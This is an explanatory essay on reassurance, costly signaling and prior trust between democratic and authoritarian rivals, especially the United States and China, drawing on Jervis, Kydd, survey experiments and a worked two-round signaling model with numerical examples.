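# Costly signaling and reassurance between democratic and authoritarian rivals

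## What reassurance is, and why different regimes find it hard

Reassurance is a state's attempt to convince a rival that it does not mean to attack or exploit it. Deterrence, its counterpart, is the attempt to convince a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. Governments reassure by withdrawing troops, admitting inspectors, accepting limits on arms or giving up a weapon they could have built. But a state planning an attack also wants its victim to feel safe, so it has reason to make the same promises as a peaceful one. Much of the theory therefore concerns acts that a peaceful state would be willing to take but an aggressive state would not.

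### The security dilemma

No world government enforces promises between states. In his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this absence permits wars. He argued that it also keeps states that are content with what they have from reaching goals they know they share, because a policy that works well if others cooperate may be disastrous if they do not.

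The security dilemma arises because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whether or not it means them to. Tanks that can retake a lost province can also seize a neighbor's. The neighbor sees the tanks, arms itself and looks for allies, and the first state takes those preparations as proof of hostility. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) points out that a state cannot guarantee its own future conduct, and that even if it is sure its rival is peaceful now, it still has to allow for the rival turning aggressive later.

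The Soviet Union, for example, needed a large army in Europe to control its East European clients, but it deployed more forces than that required and arranged them for attack. Jervis sees no reason to believe that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked all-out offensive after 1950, but Western governments had to assume the worst given the Soviet troops and doctrine. The United States responded with larger nuclear forces and more varied options for using them, which in turn threatened the Soviet Union. Jervis argues that a defensive posture would have reassured the West and served Soviet interests too.

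### Two models that call for opposite policies

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivals go to war. In the spiral model, both sides are afraid. One government threatens the other, expecting it to back down, but the frightened rival arms instead. In the deterrence model, one side is aggressive. The other makes concessions, expecting them to satisfy the aggressor, but the aggressor concludes that it can gain more by pressing harder. Course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare point out that both models explain war by a policy that was supposed to bring compliance and did not, although the policies are opposites. They add that often one of the two policies will work while the other makes things worse, so a government that misjudges its rival can do harm with a policy that would have succeeded against a different one.

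Misjudgment is easy, because fear and ambition can produce the same behavior. Western leaders took the North Korean invasion of 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand. It now seems clear, Jervis writes, that Stalin approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. The Cuban missile crisis is even harder to classify, because the answer depends on how far back one traces Khrushchev's motives. At first sight, he put missiles in Cuba to protect the island and offset American nuclear superiority, which are defensive aims. Some historians hold that he wanted them to press the West over Berlin, which is an offensive aim. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, which looks defensive again.

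A spiral can also occur without anyone being mistaken. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes a kind that stems from the security dilemma, in which a state knowingly takes protective measures that also threaten others. Better understanding would not be enough to stop such a spiral. The state would need a way to protect itself that alarmed its rival less, or evidence that it could safely do with less protection.

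### Types of state and types of signal

The models in this field simplify states into two types. A security-seeking state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, while an expansionist state, often called "greedy", prefers the reverse. For both types, the worst outcome is to cooperate while the rival takes advantage. So a security-seeking state may arm against another security-seeking state, even though it would rather both disarmed, because it does not know which type it faces.

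Prior trust is how likely a state (the receiver) thinks it is, before any signal, that its rival (the sender) is security-seeking. Suppose the receiver's prior trust is 40 percent, and it expects 80 percent of security-seeking states but only 20 percent of expansionist ones to make a particular concession. If the sender makes the concession, Bayes' rule raises trust to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73 percent. If both types were equally likely to make it, trust would stay at 40 percent.

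A used-car sale works on the same principle. Only the seller knows whether the car is sound. "It runs perfectly" is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make, so honest and dishonest sellers can both make it. Suppose a year's warranty would cost the owner of a sound car about $100 in repairs and the owner of a bad one about $2,000, and that either seller gets $1,000 more if the buyer believes the car is good. An honest seller would then gain $900 by offering the warranty, while a dishonest one would lose $1,000. This makes the warranty a costly signal, an act that informs because a dishonest sender would find it too expensive to copy. It is also a separating signal, since only one type of seller sends it. Separation depends on the stakes. If being believed were worth $3,000, both types would offer the warranty and the buyer would learn nothing from it.

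A state with a nervous neighbor can declare that it has no designs on the neighbor's land, but this is cheap talk. It can also build fortifications and forgo the tanks and bridging equipment that an invasion would need. An expansionist state would have to give up its plan to do this, while a security-seeking state would give up only equipment it did not intend to use. Andrew Kydd (2000) built the standard model of such signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. In his model, reassurance works if trustworthy states will take larger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones.

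Real states fit the two types only roughly. Jervis notes that few are wholly satisfied and that most would take a gain that required little sacrifice or risk. Some expand because they are insecure. If two states each feel safe only with the larger army, no agreement can make both feel safe, even if both sincerely want security. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma.

### Why reassuring is harder than threatening

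A state that threatens war also needs costly signals to be believed. Scholars widely accept that such threats can be credible, but they disagree far more about whether reassurance can be. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) asks why the methods that make threats credible should not also work for reassurance.

In reassurance, the sender has an incentive to exaggerate how compatible its goals are with the receiver's, whereas in coercive bargaining, where two states haggle over a disputed asset under the threat of force, it has an incentive to exaggerate how much they conflict, so as to get more. A state has a motive to reassure only if the receiver is unsure of its goals, those goals are not so hostile that it would rather seize what it wants at once, and the receiver can protect itself in ways that hurt the sender, such as containing it or arming against it. States often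 coerce and reassure at the same time. A threat such as "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other side believes that stopping will save it, a point Yoder takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

Shifts in power are the most obvious obstacle to reassurance. A rising state that wants to overturn the existing order has good reason to behave well while it is weak, because open ambition would bring opposition that could stop its rise. Its good behavior therefore reveals little about its aims. Yoder writes that China had shown no significant revisionism in the early 2000s, yet some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have cooperated then, since cooperation kept its economy growing and held off containment. A peaceful China could hardly have ruled out that suspicion. The same shift in power makes a rising state's threats more credible, because a state that is willing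 to fight now will be more willing later, when it is stronger.

Reassurance also usually burdens honest states more than threats do. The warranty cost the owner of the sound car very little, and many threats are similar. A leader who publicly vows to defend an island, and means it, loses nothing by the vow, because the penalty comes only from backing down. But a state that cuts its forces to calm a rival becomes weaker against third parties as well as the rival. Even the fortifications in the military example cost the honest state extra when offensive weapons would give more protection for the money. When defense is cheaper, the honest state pays nothing extra, but many moderately expansionist states would buy defenses too, so the signal singles out only the most aggressive states. The leading weapons of an era also often serve attack and defense equally well. Peaceful states therefore avoid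 strong signals and send weak ones, which hostile states can copy.

Receivers may also be unable to tell what a signal is about. China's push for control of the South China Sea could come from a desire for natural resources, regional military power, command of trade routes or national pride. Washington has much less to fear from the desire for resources or pride than from the other two motives, so Beijing has an incentive to cite the harmless ones even if they are not its real motives. Nazi Germany did this in the 1930s when it presented its aggression as the reunification of ethnic Germans. Receivers can also infer too much hostility. The United States quarreled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere in the late 19th century, but its aims elsewhere largely matched Britain's. In bargaining, by contrast, a state gains by saying truthfully which issue it cares about most. In the 1960s, the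 United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin easier to believe.

Yoder's comparison rests mainly on the kinds of signal scholars have described, and he grants that how often states use each kind is an empirical question. He does not conclude that reassurance is impossible. For instance, a declining power can apply limited containment whatever the rising state does, so that a hostile state gains less by pretending to be friendly.

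### Democracies and autocracies

In a democracy, voters choose their leaders, and can remove them, in free and fair elections between competing parties. In an autocracy, a ruler, party, family or army decides who governs, even if the state holds elections. A mixed pair is a democracy and an autocracy that are rivals.

The pair writers discuss most often today is the United States and China. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into four types. It classes China as a closed autocracy, the type without multiparty elections for the executive. It classes the United States as an electoral democracy, one step below the liberal democracies, where courts and the legislature also constrain the executive and the law protects civil liberties. The United States had held the higher rank for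 more than 50 years, and the report marks it as a borderline case that might still belong there.

The American score on the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, according to V-Dem's Steering Committee. The uncertainty range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62. The losses were mainly in constraints on the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Scores for elections barely moved, partly because experts rate most of them only in election years. The two countries are therefore still a mixed pair, but an outsider judging American intentions can rely less than before on Congress to restrain a president.

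Democratic and authoritarian governments find reassurance hard for different reasons, as the Cold War shows. In Jervis's account, Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify repression and his own absolute power, so a friendly world threatened him at home. It is hard to see what would have made him feel secure, short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe. Few civilian leaders under Brezhnev knew much about the army's offensive posture, and he avoided challenging the generals over it. On the American side, one school of historians argues that Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet danger to win over the public, and that once voters were alarmed, any leader who tried to reduce tensions could expect to suffer for it. Ideology made reassurance even harder, because cutting tanks does not address a government's fears if it thinks its rival's political system is itself the danger.

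Advanced AI raises the problem again, because Washington and Beijing may each fear that the other might use a large lead to coerce it or to make the lead permanent. Either can promise restraint, but a government that meant to break the promise could make it just as easily. A government that expects AI to shift the balance of power quickly also has the reason Yoder gives for doubting a rising state's good behavior.

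## Estimating how much distrust regime type creates

A government has to guess at its rival's aims before the rival has offered anything. It usually knows the rival's political system better than it knows those aims, so the system shapes the guess. Analysts in a democracy may reason that a ruler who jails opponents at home will treat foreigners no better, while those in an autocracy may reason that a country that calls their government illegitimate will try to remove it. Both are using regime type to set what the models call prior trust.

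The usual argument for basing trust on regime type is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. This gives democracies some grounds to trust each other, but it offers a democracy and an autocracy very little reason for mutual trust, because democracies do fight autocracies. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* (Scholten and Zhirkov, 2025) cites earlier research finding that autocracies attack democracies no less than they attack each other. On this evidence, a Chinese official who knows that the United States holds free elections has no reason to think it harmless to China.

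### What the survey experiments found

Wars are rare and rivals differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of regime type from historical cases. Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing a country and changing one fact about it. Tomz and Weeks (2013) did this in British and American opinion polls for *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*. Respondents read about a country close to building a nuclear weapon, randomly described as a democracy or a non-democracy, and said whether they would support a military strike on it. In Britain, about 34 percent supported striking the non-democracy and 21 percent the democracy. In the United States, the figures were about 53 and 42 percent.

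Respondents also answered questions meant to explain the gaps of 13 and 11 points. Those who read about a democracy found the country less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it, but they did not expect a strike to cost much more or to be likelier to fail. Only the difference in perceived threat is about trust, since someone can think a democracy just as dangerous as a dictatorship and still feel it is wrong to bomb people who chose their own government. The gaps therefore overstate how much less these respondents trusted autocracies.

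Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran the experiment in China. The hypothetical country was six months from its first nuclear bomb, its conventional forces were half as strong as China's, and its motives were unclear. Support for Chinese participation in a strike was 38.8 percent if the country was not a democracy and 32.9 percent if it was. This 5.9-point gap is about half the size of the British and American gaps. An alliance with China lowered support by 5.2 points, while heavy trade with China made almost no difference.

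One objection is that "democracy" may mean something else to Chinese respondents, whose government describes its own system as democratic. Bell and Quek looked at respondents with more exposure to the outside world, such as those who spoke a foreign language or had recently traveled abroad. If a different understanding of "democracy" explained the result, these people should have reacted more strongly to the word, but their reactions were similar or weaker. The test is indirect, because a person can travel abroad and still hold the official view of what democracy is. The Chinese questionnaire is weaker evidence on why respondents held back, because it asked them to explain their choice in their own words rather than to rate threat, morality and cost separately.

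Other studies disagree about how far the pattern extends. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known experiments, including the one on the democratic peace, in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They found broadly similar results, but all seven countries are democracies. In *How ‘Democratic’ is the Democratic Peace*, Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2020) found weaker support in China for Bell and Quek's result once they accounted for whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. The Chinese effect is best treated as small and unsettled. Even if it is real, it concerns an unnamed democracy with no history of quarrels with China, so it does not show that Chinese respondents trust the United States.

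### From publics to officials

Ordinary citizens do not write intelligence estimates or decide whether to accept an arms proposal, so Scholten and Zhirkov compared their judgments with those of government employees. In 2023 they gave the same task to 985 members of the American public and 147 employees of the US State Department. Each respondent saw six pairs of invented countries and chose which country in each pair the United States would be more justified in attacking. The countries varied in regime, religion, military strength, trade and alliance with the United States, as did the stated reason for attacking them.

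Both the officials and the public were more reluctant to attack democracies, but the officials were much more so. The officials also gave more weight to alliances and trade. Part of the difference is probably because the officials were better educated and less ethnocentric, traits associated with greater reluctance to strike democracies within the public sample. On this evidence, surveys of the American public show the direction of official opinion but understate its strength. However, the officials had answered an advertisement on LinkedIn, and diplomats may differ from the generals and politicians who also shape such decisions.

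No comparable study of Chinese officials exists, and public opinion is less closely tied to government decisions in China. In a 2015 survey experiment there, Quek and Johnston studied how leaders might make concessions in a territorial dispute easier for the public to accept, such as by invoking China's "peaceful identity" or the damage conflict would do to its development. They argue that leaders may want more flexibility in a crisis, not less. If leaders can shift opinion this way, a poll taken beforehand is a poor guide to what they will do. Scholten and Zhirkov raise the possibility that foreign policy experts in authoritarian countries do not share their publics' reluctance to fight democracies.

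### How leaders read a rival's political system

Historical research offers more direct evidence about the leaders who make decisions. Barbara Farnham, in *The Theory of Democratic Peace and Threat Perception* (2003), argues that democratic leaders watch how a rival behaves in a dispute. They have learned from their own careers that politics works through bargaining, in which each side gets something and nobody takes everything by force. A rival that bargains this way seems manageable to them even if its demands are large, while one that refuses seems dangerous even if its present demand is modest.

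Farnham's main case is Franklin Roosevelt's view of Germany during the Munich crisis of September 1938. Britain and France were ready to let Hitler have the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, but he demanded immediate occupation and threatened war over how the handover would take place. It mattered to Roosevelt that Hitler preferred force when he could have had the territory by agreement. Within weeks Roosevelt was pressing for a huge increase in American aircraft production. Germany had been a dictatorship since 1933, so its regime cannot explain why his view changed so sharply that autumn. If she is right, an autocracy can improve its standing with a democracy through conduct alone.

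Mark Haas puts more weight on ideology. In *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* (2005), he argues that leaders feel more threatened by a rival the more they disagree with its leaders about how a country should be governed, a gap he calls ideological distance. This distance matters partly because people tend to expect goodwill from those who share their principles and hostility from those who do not. Leaders also fear for their own position at home, because a successful rival system may inspire their opponents. Ideological distance also makes it easier for each side to misread what the other says.

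Unlike regime type, ideological distance can vary between politicians in the same country. In the late 1930s, many British Conservatives distrusted Moscow too much to want an alliance with it against Hitler, while most Labour politicians favored one. Geography and the balance of power were the same for both parties, so those factors cannot explain the split. Ideology does not explain all of it either. Neville Chamberlain, the Conservative prime minister, also doubted that the Soviet army could mount an effective offensive. Winston Churchill, as fierce an anti-communist as any in his party, wanted the alliance because he thought Germany was the greater danger.

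Secrecy gives democracies another reason for suspicion. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011), China has no organized opposition or strong independent group that can make the Communist Party justify its security policy. Such groups would press the army to disclose more about its doctrine and spending. The resulting secrecy is a good reason to be unsure of Chinese intentions, but not by itself a reason to think them hostile, since a peaceful government can be secretive too. The sensible response is to look for other evidence of those intentions.

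### Why autocracies fear democracies

Autocrats fear that a foreign rival will bring down their system without a war, a fear that most elected leaders do not share. In China, this fear goes back to the 1950s, when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he hoped for peaceful change in the communist world. In 1959, Mao Zedong circulated Dulles's speeches among senior colleagues as evidence of a plan to undermine socialism from within. The Chinese Communist Party still calls this danger "peaceful evolution". After the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Deng Xiaoping accused Western countries of waging a war without gun smoke to bring it about.

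The newer term, "color revolution," refers to the mass protests that toppled governments in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, which officials in Moscow and Beijing blamed on Western money and organization. Document No. 9, an internal Chinese Communist Party circular from 2013, warned officials that constitutional democracy, "universal values" and independent civil society were ideas that would weaken party rule. In 2022, Xi Jinping urged members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, to stop outside forces from instigating color revolutions.

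A ruler can invent a foreign plot to justify repression, so Chinese leaders' public speeches are weak evidence of what they believe. Private documents are stronger evidence, because Mao wrote for colleagues he had no need to impress with propaganda, and Document No. 9 became public only through a leak. A leader who sincerely fears subversion may still use that fear to justify repression.

The fear also has some basis in American conduct. Lindsey O'Rourke, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018), counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War. The United States later invaded Iraq in 2003 and took part in the NATO attacks that helped rebels overthrow Libya's government in 2011. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so those wars are a poor guide to what Washington would try against China. The covert operations are more relevant because their targets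 included the Soviet Union and Communist China. Officials in Beijing can worry about American support for dissidents, separatists or protesters without expecting an invasion.

Democracies find it hard to calm an authoritarian rival's fear that they want to change its political system. According to China's account of their November 2022 meeting, President Biden told Xi that the United States did not seek to change China's system. A president who did seek to change it could have said the same, and only two years earlier Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had called on free nations to change the Communist Party's behavior and to "empower the Chinese people". An American president cannot stop newspapers, churches, members of Congress or exile groups from attacking the Communist Party, and Chinese officials, who are used to controlling their own press, may mistake this criticism for a government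 campaign. Beijing would also learn little about American plans for its political system if the United States moved its missiles away from China.

### Rivals whose regimes stayed the same

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, reply that regime type matters little. In their view, states fear neighbors with large armies and rivals whose strength is growing, and then find fault with those countries' governments. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in the 1990s that the peace among democracies is clear only after 1945, when most of them were united by fear of the Soviet Union. If that fear explains the peace, their democratic institutions had little to do with it.

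The American opening to China is the realists' best case. In the 1960s, Washington saw Mao's China as a reckless power, possibly more dangerous than the Soviet Union. In March 1969, Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border, and both Washington and Beijing had reason to want help against Moscow. Richard Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. China was still in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's violent campaign against his opponents and the old culture, and its government was very far from American liberalism. Regime type and ideological distance had changed too little to account for the visit, but the Soviet threat to both countries had grown enough to do so.

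American views of Imperial Germany pose a more awkward problem for treating regime type as independent evidence. Ido Oren showed in 1995 that leading American scholars of the late nineteenth century, including the young Woodrow Wilson, admired German government and thought it advanced. By 1917, Wilson was leading a war against German autocracy. Germany's constitution had changed little, but its relations with the United States had become much worse. In Oren's account, Americans had come to judge political systems by new standards that their enemies failed to meet. They called Germany an autocracy at least partly because it was a rival, and its being an autocracy then seemed to explain the rivalry.

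Chinese fears have also shifted with military changes. *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, published by APLN, a network of former officials and experts on nuclear risks in Asia, quotes research on Chinese fears that the United States might use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. Although the United States remained a democracy throughout, those fears grew as the conventional balance in the region shifted and Washington developed lower-yield warheads.

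Power alone does not explain whom states fear. Britain has enough nuclear weapons to devastate the United States, yet no American government plans against a British attack. The survey experiments support the same conclusion, because Bell and Quek told their Chinese respondents the same thing about the country's military strength whatever its regime, and varied alliances and trade independently. Together, the cases suggest that regime and ideology affect how suspicious a state is at first, while power, common enemies and the rival's conduct can greatly increase or reduce that suspicion.

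Recent American opinion has shifted in the same way. In a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 33 percent of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier, and the share with an unfavorable view fell from 81 to 77 percent. These questions measure general hostility more than beliefs about Chinese intentions, but the answers show that even a low opinion of a rival can soften while its political system stays the same.

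Persuading people directly seems to be harder. Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in 2020 and 2023 on how each public saw the other country's military moves. They prompted respondents to think about four things that should ease a security dilemma: whether weapons were clearly defensive, the two countries' economic ties, their nuclear arsenals, and the fact that each side's precautions frighten the other. None of the prompts reduced the sense of threat much. But the experiments tested arguments rather than concessions, so people unmoved by a reminder about trade might still react to a rival that dismantled missiles.

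### When regime type is evidence and when it is a stereotype

Regime type is sound evidence if it helps predict how a state will act and the receiver has no better information. A receiver who knows nothing else about a rival can reasonably start from how similar governments have behaved. "Autocracy" is often too broad a category for this. Jessica Weeks, in "Strongmen and Straw Men" (2012), found that personal dictators and military rulers start more conflicts than democracies do, but that civilian party regimes whose leaders answer to other officials do not. The internal politics of the Chinese Communist Party are therefore relevant when other governments estimate how China will act. China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and if Xi's colleagues can no longer restrain him, the record of party regimes under collective leadership has become a worse guide to his behavior.

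A regime label becomes a stereotype when people use it to infer facts it does not establish. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that this happens in survey experiments. Americans who read "democracy", they argue, picture a mostly white country, and this picture, more than the system of government, makes them unwilling to attack. If they are right, part of what looks like distrust of autocracy is racial prejudice, which a rival could not remove by changing its behavior.

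Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reexamined the same data and disagreed. The racial explanation requires that the word "democracy" make people think of a white population, and that people be less willing to attack a white country. When respondents in an earlier survey described the imaginary country in their own words, none mentioned skin color, and on average fewer than one in 20 used an ethnic or geographic term. Respondents were also not significantly more willing to attack a country with a nonwhite majority, and they were still less willing to attack democracies when the text stated the population's race. The reply is convincing on race, at least for these American data, but it does not rule out other confounding factors, such as religion. Johns and Davies, in *Democratic Peace or Clash of Civilizations*, varied both the regime and the main religion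 of the target, and found that the British and American publics were somewhat more willing to use force against dictatorships, but also against Islamic countries.

Governments can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose analysts trust a rival less because it is an autocracy and autocracies tend to hide their forces. If the rival then opens its bases to inspectors, the analysts have direct evidence about its secrecy. They would be ignoring that evidence if they kept marking the rival down for secrecy because it is an autocracy. They could still worry about other things, such as how easily one ruler could reverse the policy. Psychological biases can further distort how governments read a signal, but low prior trust is enough to create disagreement even between receivers who reason perfectly.

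### How two receivers read the same signal

Suppose that two governments watch a rival withdraw troops from a border. The first has prior trust of 0.5. The second has prior trust of 0.1, perhaps because it takes the rival's regime as strong evidence of hostility. Both believe that 80 percent of security-seeking states would make the withdrawal and that 20 percent of expansionist ones would. Bayes' rule gives their new levels of trust:

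- First receiver: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80
- Second receiver: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

The two governments agree on the facts and on what the withdrawal means, but the first now thinks the rival is probably peaceful, while the second still thinks it probably is not. If each would cooperate only when it puts the chance that the rival is peaceful above 0.6, the withdrawal persuades only the first to cooperate. The rival may conclude that the second government is acting in bad faith, even though that government has tripled its estimate of that chance.

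Further signals narrow the gap, provided that each one is as informative as the first:

| Signals received | Trust, starting at 0.5 | Trust, starting at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Two | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Later signals may be less informative than the table assumes, because an expansionist state that has already withdrawn some troops to deceive its rival may well be willing to withdraw a few more. The sender could instead send one stronger signal. For that signal alone to bring the second receiver to 0.8, a security-seeking state would have to be 36 times as likely to send it as an expansionist one, compared with four times for the withdrawal. If 80 percent of security-seeking states would send it, only about 2 percent of expansionist states could be willing to do the same.

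*Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, a set of laboratory experiments on Kydd's model, found that signals changed behavior in the direction the model predicts, but that players cooperated much less often than it predicts. The success of reassurance also depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other at the start. Laboratory players have no armies or voters to worry about, so the exact rates mean little for governments. Still, a sender that faces deep distrust over its regime should expect to need a larger concession than the arithmetic alone implies.

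## Working out how large a first concession must be

A government that distrusts its rival can refuse every agreement or try a limited one and see how the rival behaves. The stakes must be large enough that an expansionist rival won't honor the limited agreement just to cheat on a bigger one later, but small enough that a security-seeking state will dare to take part. Kydd's model of reassurance deals with this problem. He applied it in 2000 to Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War and returned to it in a 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*.

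### The two-round model

Two states deal with each other twice. Each knows its own type but at first can judge the other's only from prior trust. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. After the first round, each sees the other's choice and revises its trust. The second round settles the main question, such as whether both armies leave a disputed border for good. The first round has the same structure but can have different stakes.

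In a single round, an expansionist state does better by defecting whatever its rival does. A second round gives it a reason to cooperate in the first. If it defects in the first round, it may exploit a trusting rival, but that rival will not trust it again. If it cooperates, it gives up the immediate gain and risks a loss if the rival defects, but it may get the chance to cheat when more is at stake.

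A security-seeking state runs the same risk in the first round as a state that plans to exploit its rival in the second, but it hopes for lasting cooperation. Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A first concession therefore works if its risk is worth running for the security-seeking state but not for the exploitative one.

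### When prior trust is enough

An example shows how to find such a step. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real pair of states.

- Mutual cooperation is worth 1 to either type, and mutual defection is worth 0.
- A state that cooperates while its rival defects loses 0.9. Call this loss *k*.
- A state that defects while its rival cooperates gets 1.5 if it is expansionist (*H*) and −0.1 if it is security-seeking (*L*). The security-seeking state would slightly prefer no agreement at all to cheating a cooperative partner.

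Suppose first that there is only one round, and call prior trust *p*. A security-seeking state that cooperates gets 1 if its rival is also security-seeking and loses 0.9 if it is expansionist, so its expected payoff is *p* − 0.9(1 − *p*). If it defects, its expected payoff is −0.1*p*. Cooperation is better when *p* is at least 0.45. In general, the threshold is *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*), which here is 0.9/2.0.

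Above the threshold, security-seeking states will cooperate on the main question without any signal, which makes them easy to deceive. According to *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, when trust is high and the first round matters little, both security-seeking and expansionist states cooperate in the first round, and the expansionist states cheat in the second. The receiver learns nothing from the first round but already trusts the other state enough to cooperate in the second.

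### Finding the right size

Now suppose that each side's prior trust is 0.3, too low for cooperation on the main question. The two states add a first round and multiply all its gains and losses by *s*. If *s* is 0.5, each outcome matters half as much as in the second round. For the first round to provide a separating signal, security-seeking states must cooperate in it and expansionist ones must defect. In the second round, a security-seeking state then cooperates only with a rival that cooperated in the first. These strategies hold only if neither type would do better by switching.

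An expansionist state compares two plans:

- If it defects at once, it has a 0.3 chance of exploiting a security-seeking rival, so it expects 0.3 × 1.5*s* = 0.45*s*. The second round brings it nothing.
- If it imitates a security-seeking state, it has a 0.3 chance of getting *s* now and 1.5 later, and a 0.7 chance of losing 0.9*s* to another expansionist state. It expects 0.45 − 0.33*s*.

Defecting at once pays better if *s* is at least 0.45/0.78, or about 0.58.

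A security-seeking state makes a similar comparison:

- If it cooperates, it has a 0.3 chance of getting *s* now and 1 later, and a 0.7 chance of losing 0.9*s*. It expects 0.3 − 0.33*s*.
- If it refuses, it expects −0.03*s*, and its rival takes it for an expansionist state.

Cooperating is at least as good if *s* is no more than 1.0. The first step must therefore put between about 58 and 100 percent as much at stake as the main agreement. Three possible sizes show what happens inside and outside that range:

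| Stakes of first round (*s*) | Expansionist state defects at once | Expansionist state imitates | Security-seeking state refuses | Security-seeking state cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1.4 | 0.63 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

If the size of the first concession is 0.2, both types would rather cooperate, so the concession no longer separates them. At 1.4, neither type will cooperate. The two types choose differently only at 0.8.

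For other values, the two limits are:

- Expansionist states decline to imitate if *s* ≥ *pH* / [*p*(*H* − 1) + (1 − *p*)*k*].
- Security-seeking states dare to cooperate if *s* ≤ *p* / [(1 − *p*)*k* − *p*(1 − *L*)].

The second limit applies only when trust is below 0.45, which makes its denominator positive. Above that level, security-seeking states will cooperate no matter how large the first round is.

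The number of troops or missiles involved does not measure the stakes. A government that gives up half of its missiles may put far more than half of its security at risk if the remaining half could not survive an attack, or almost none if the missiles it scraps were obsolete.

Even a first concession of the right size can fail. If each state expects the other to defect in both rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in either. Yoder and Haynes, political scientists who tested the model in the laboratory, follow Kydd in setting this outcome aside. They reason that two states that trust each other enough would be unlikely to settle on an outcome that is worse for both. But two governments with a long history of broken agreements might still settle on it.

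### Whether a suitable first step always exists

The lower the trust, the smaller the first step has to be. At a prior trust of 0.2, the first steps that separate the types range only from about 0.37 to 0.40. Security-seeking states see a greater risk of loss, so they will risk only a little. Expansionist states see less chance of finding a victim in the second round, so a smaller risk is enough to deter them. But the upper limit falls faster than the lower one. The two meet at a prior trust of about 0.17, and below that no first step separates the types.

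Kydd is more optimistic in his 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes quote him as writing that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". In their account of his reasoning, both types of state lose equally if they cooperate and the rival defects, but only expansionist states also give up a chance to gain by exploiting the rival. Security-seeking states are therefore always more willing to cooperate, so there must be some level of stakes at which only they cooperate.

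The example satisfies both of these premises, yet its range disappears at low trust because expansionist states have more to gain in the second round. When trust is close to zero, either type of state is almost certain to lose 0.9*s* by cooperating in the first round. A security-seeking state accepts that risk for mutual cooperation worth 1, while an expansionist state accepts it for exploitation worth 1.5. The expansionist state will therefore take the larger risk, which is the reverse of Kydd's central condition.

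Suppose instead that an expansionist state values exploitation at 1 and mutual cooperation at 0.5. It still prefers exploitation by the same margin, but its greatest possible gain no longer exceeds that of a security-seeking state. With everything else unchanged, a suitable first step then exists at every level of trust above zero:

| Prior trust | Range of *s* if exploitation is worth 1.5 | Range of *s* if exploitation is worth 1 |
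|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.81 to 4.0 | 0.54 to 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 to 1.0 | 0.38 to 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.057 to 0.063 |

The payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to illustrate the model resemble the right-hand column, because the best outcome is worth 2 to both types. The claim that a first step always exists therefore depends on how much an expansionist state gains from successful deception compared with how much a peaceful state gains from cooperation. The comparison must also account for any difference in what the two types lose when a rival cheats them. A government deciding how large a concession to make needs to estimate both what an expansionist rival would gain from deception and how likely its rival is to be expansionist. A rival that could use deception only to seize a few islands has much less reason to imitate a peaceful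 state than one that could use it to dominate its region.

Trust may also be unequal, especially in a mixed pair. In the example, if one state's trust is 0.3 and the other's is 0.2, no first round with equal stakes will work, because the first state's range starts at 0.58 and the second's ends at 0.40. The more trusting state would have to put more at stake. An expansionist government that expects a peaceful partner sees a better chance of cheating it later, so a larger risk is needed to deter that government. According to Yoder and Haynes, Kydd's book shows that unequal trust leaves the main results of his model unchanged. In practice, though, two governments might struggle to agree on a first step that requires more of one than of the other.

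### The offensive-realist objection

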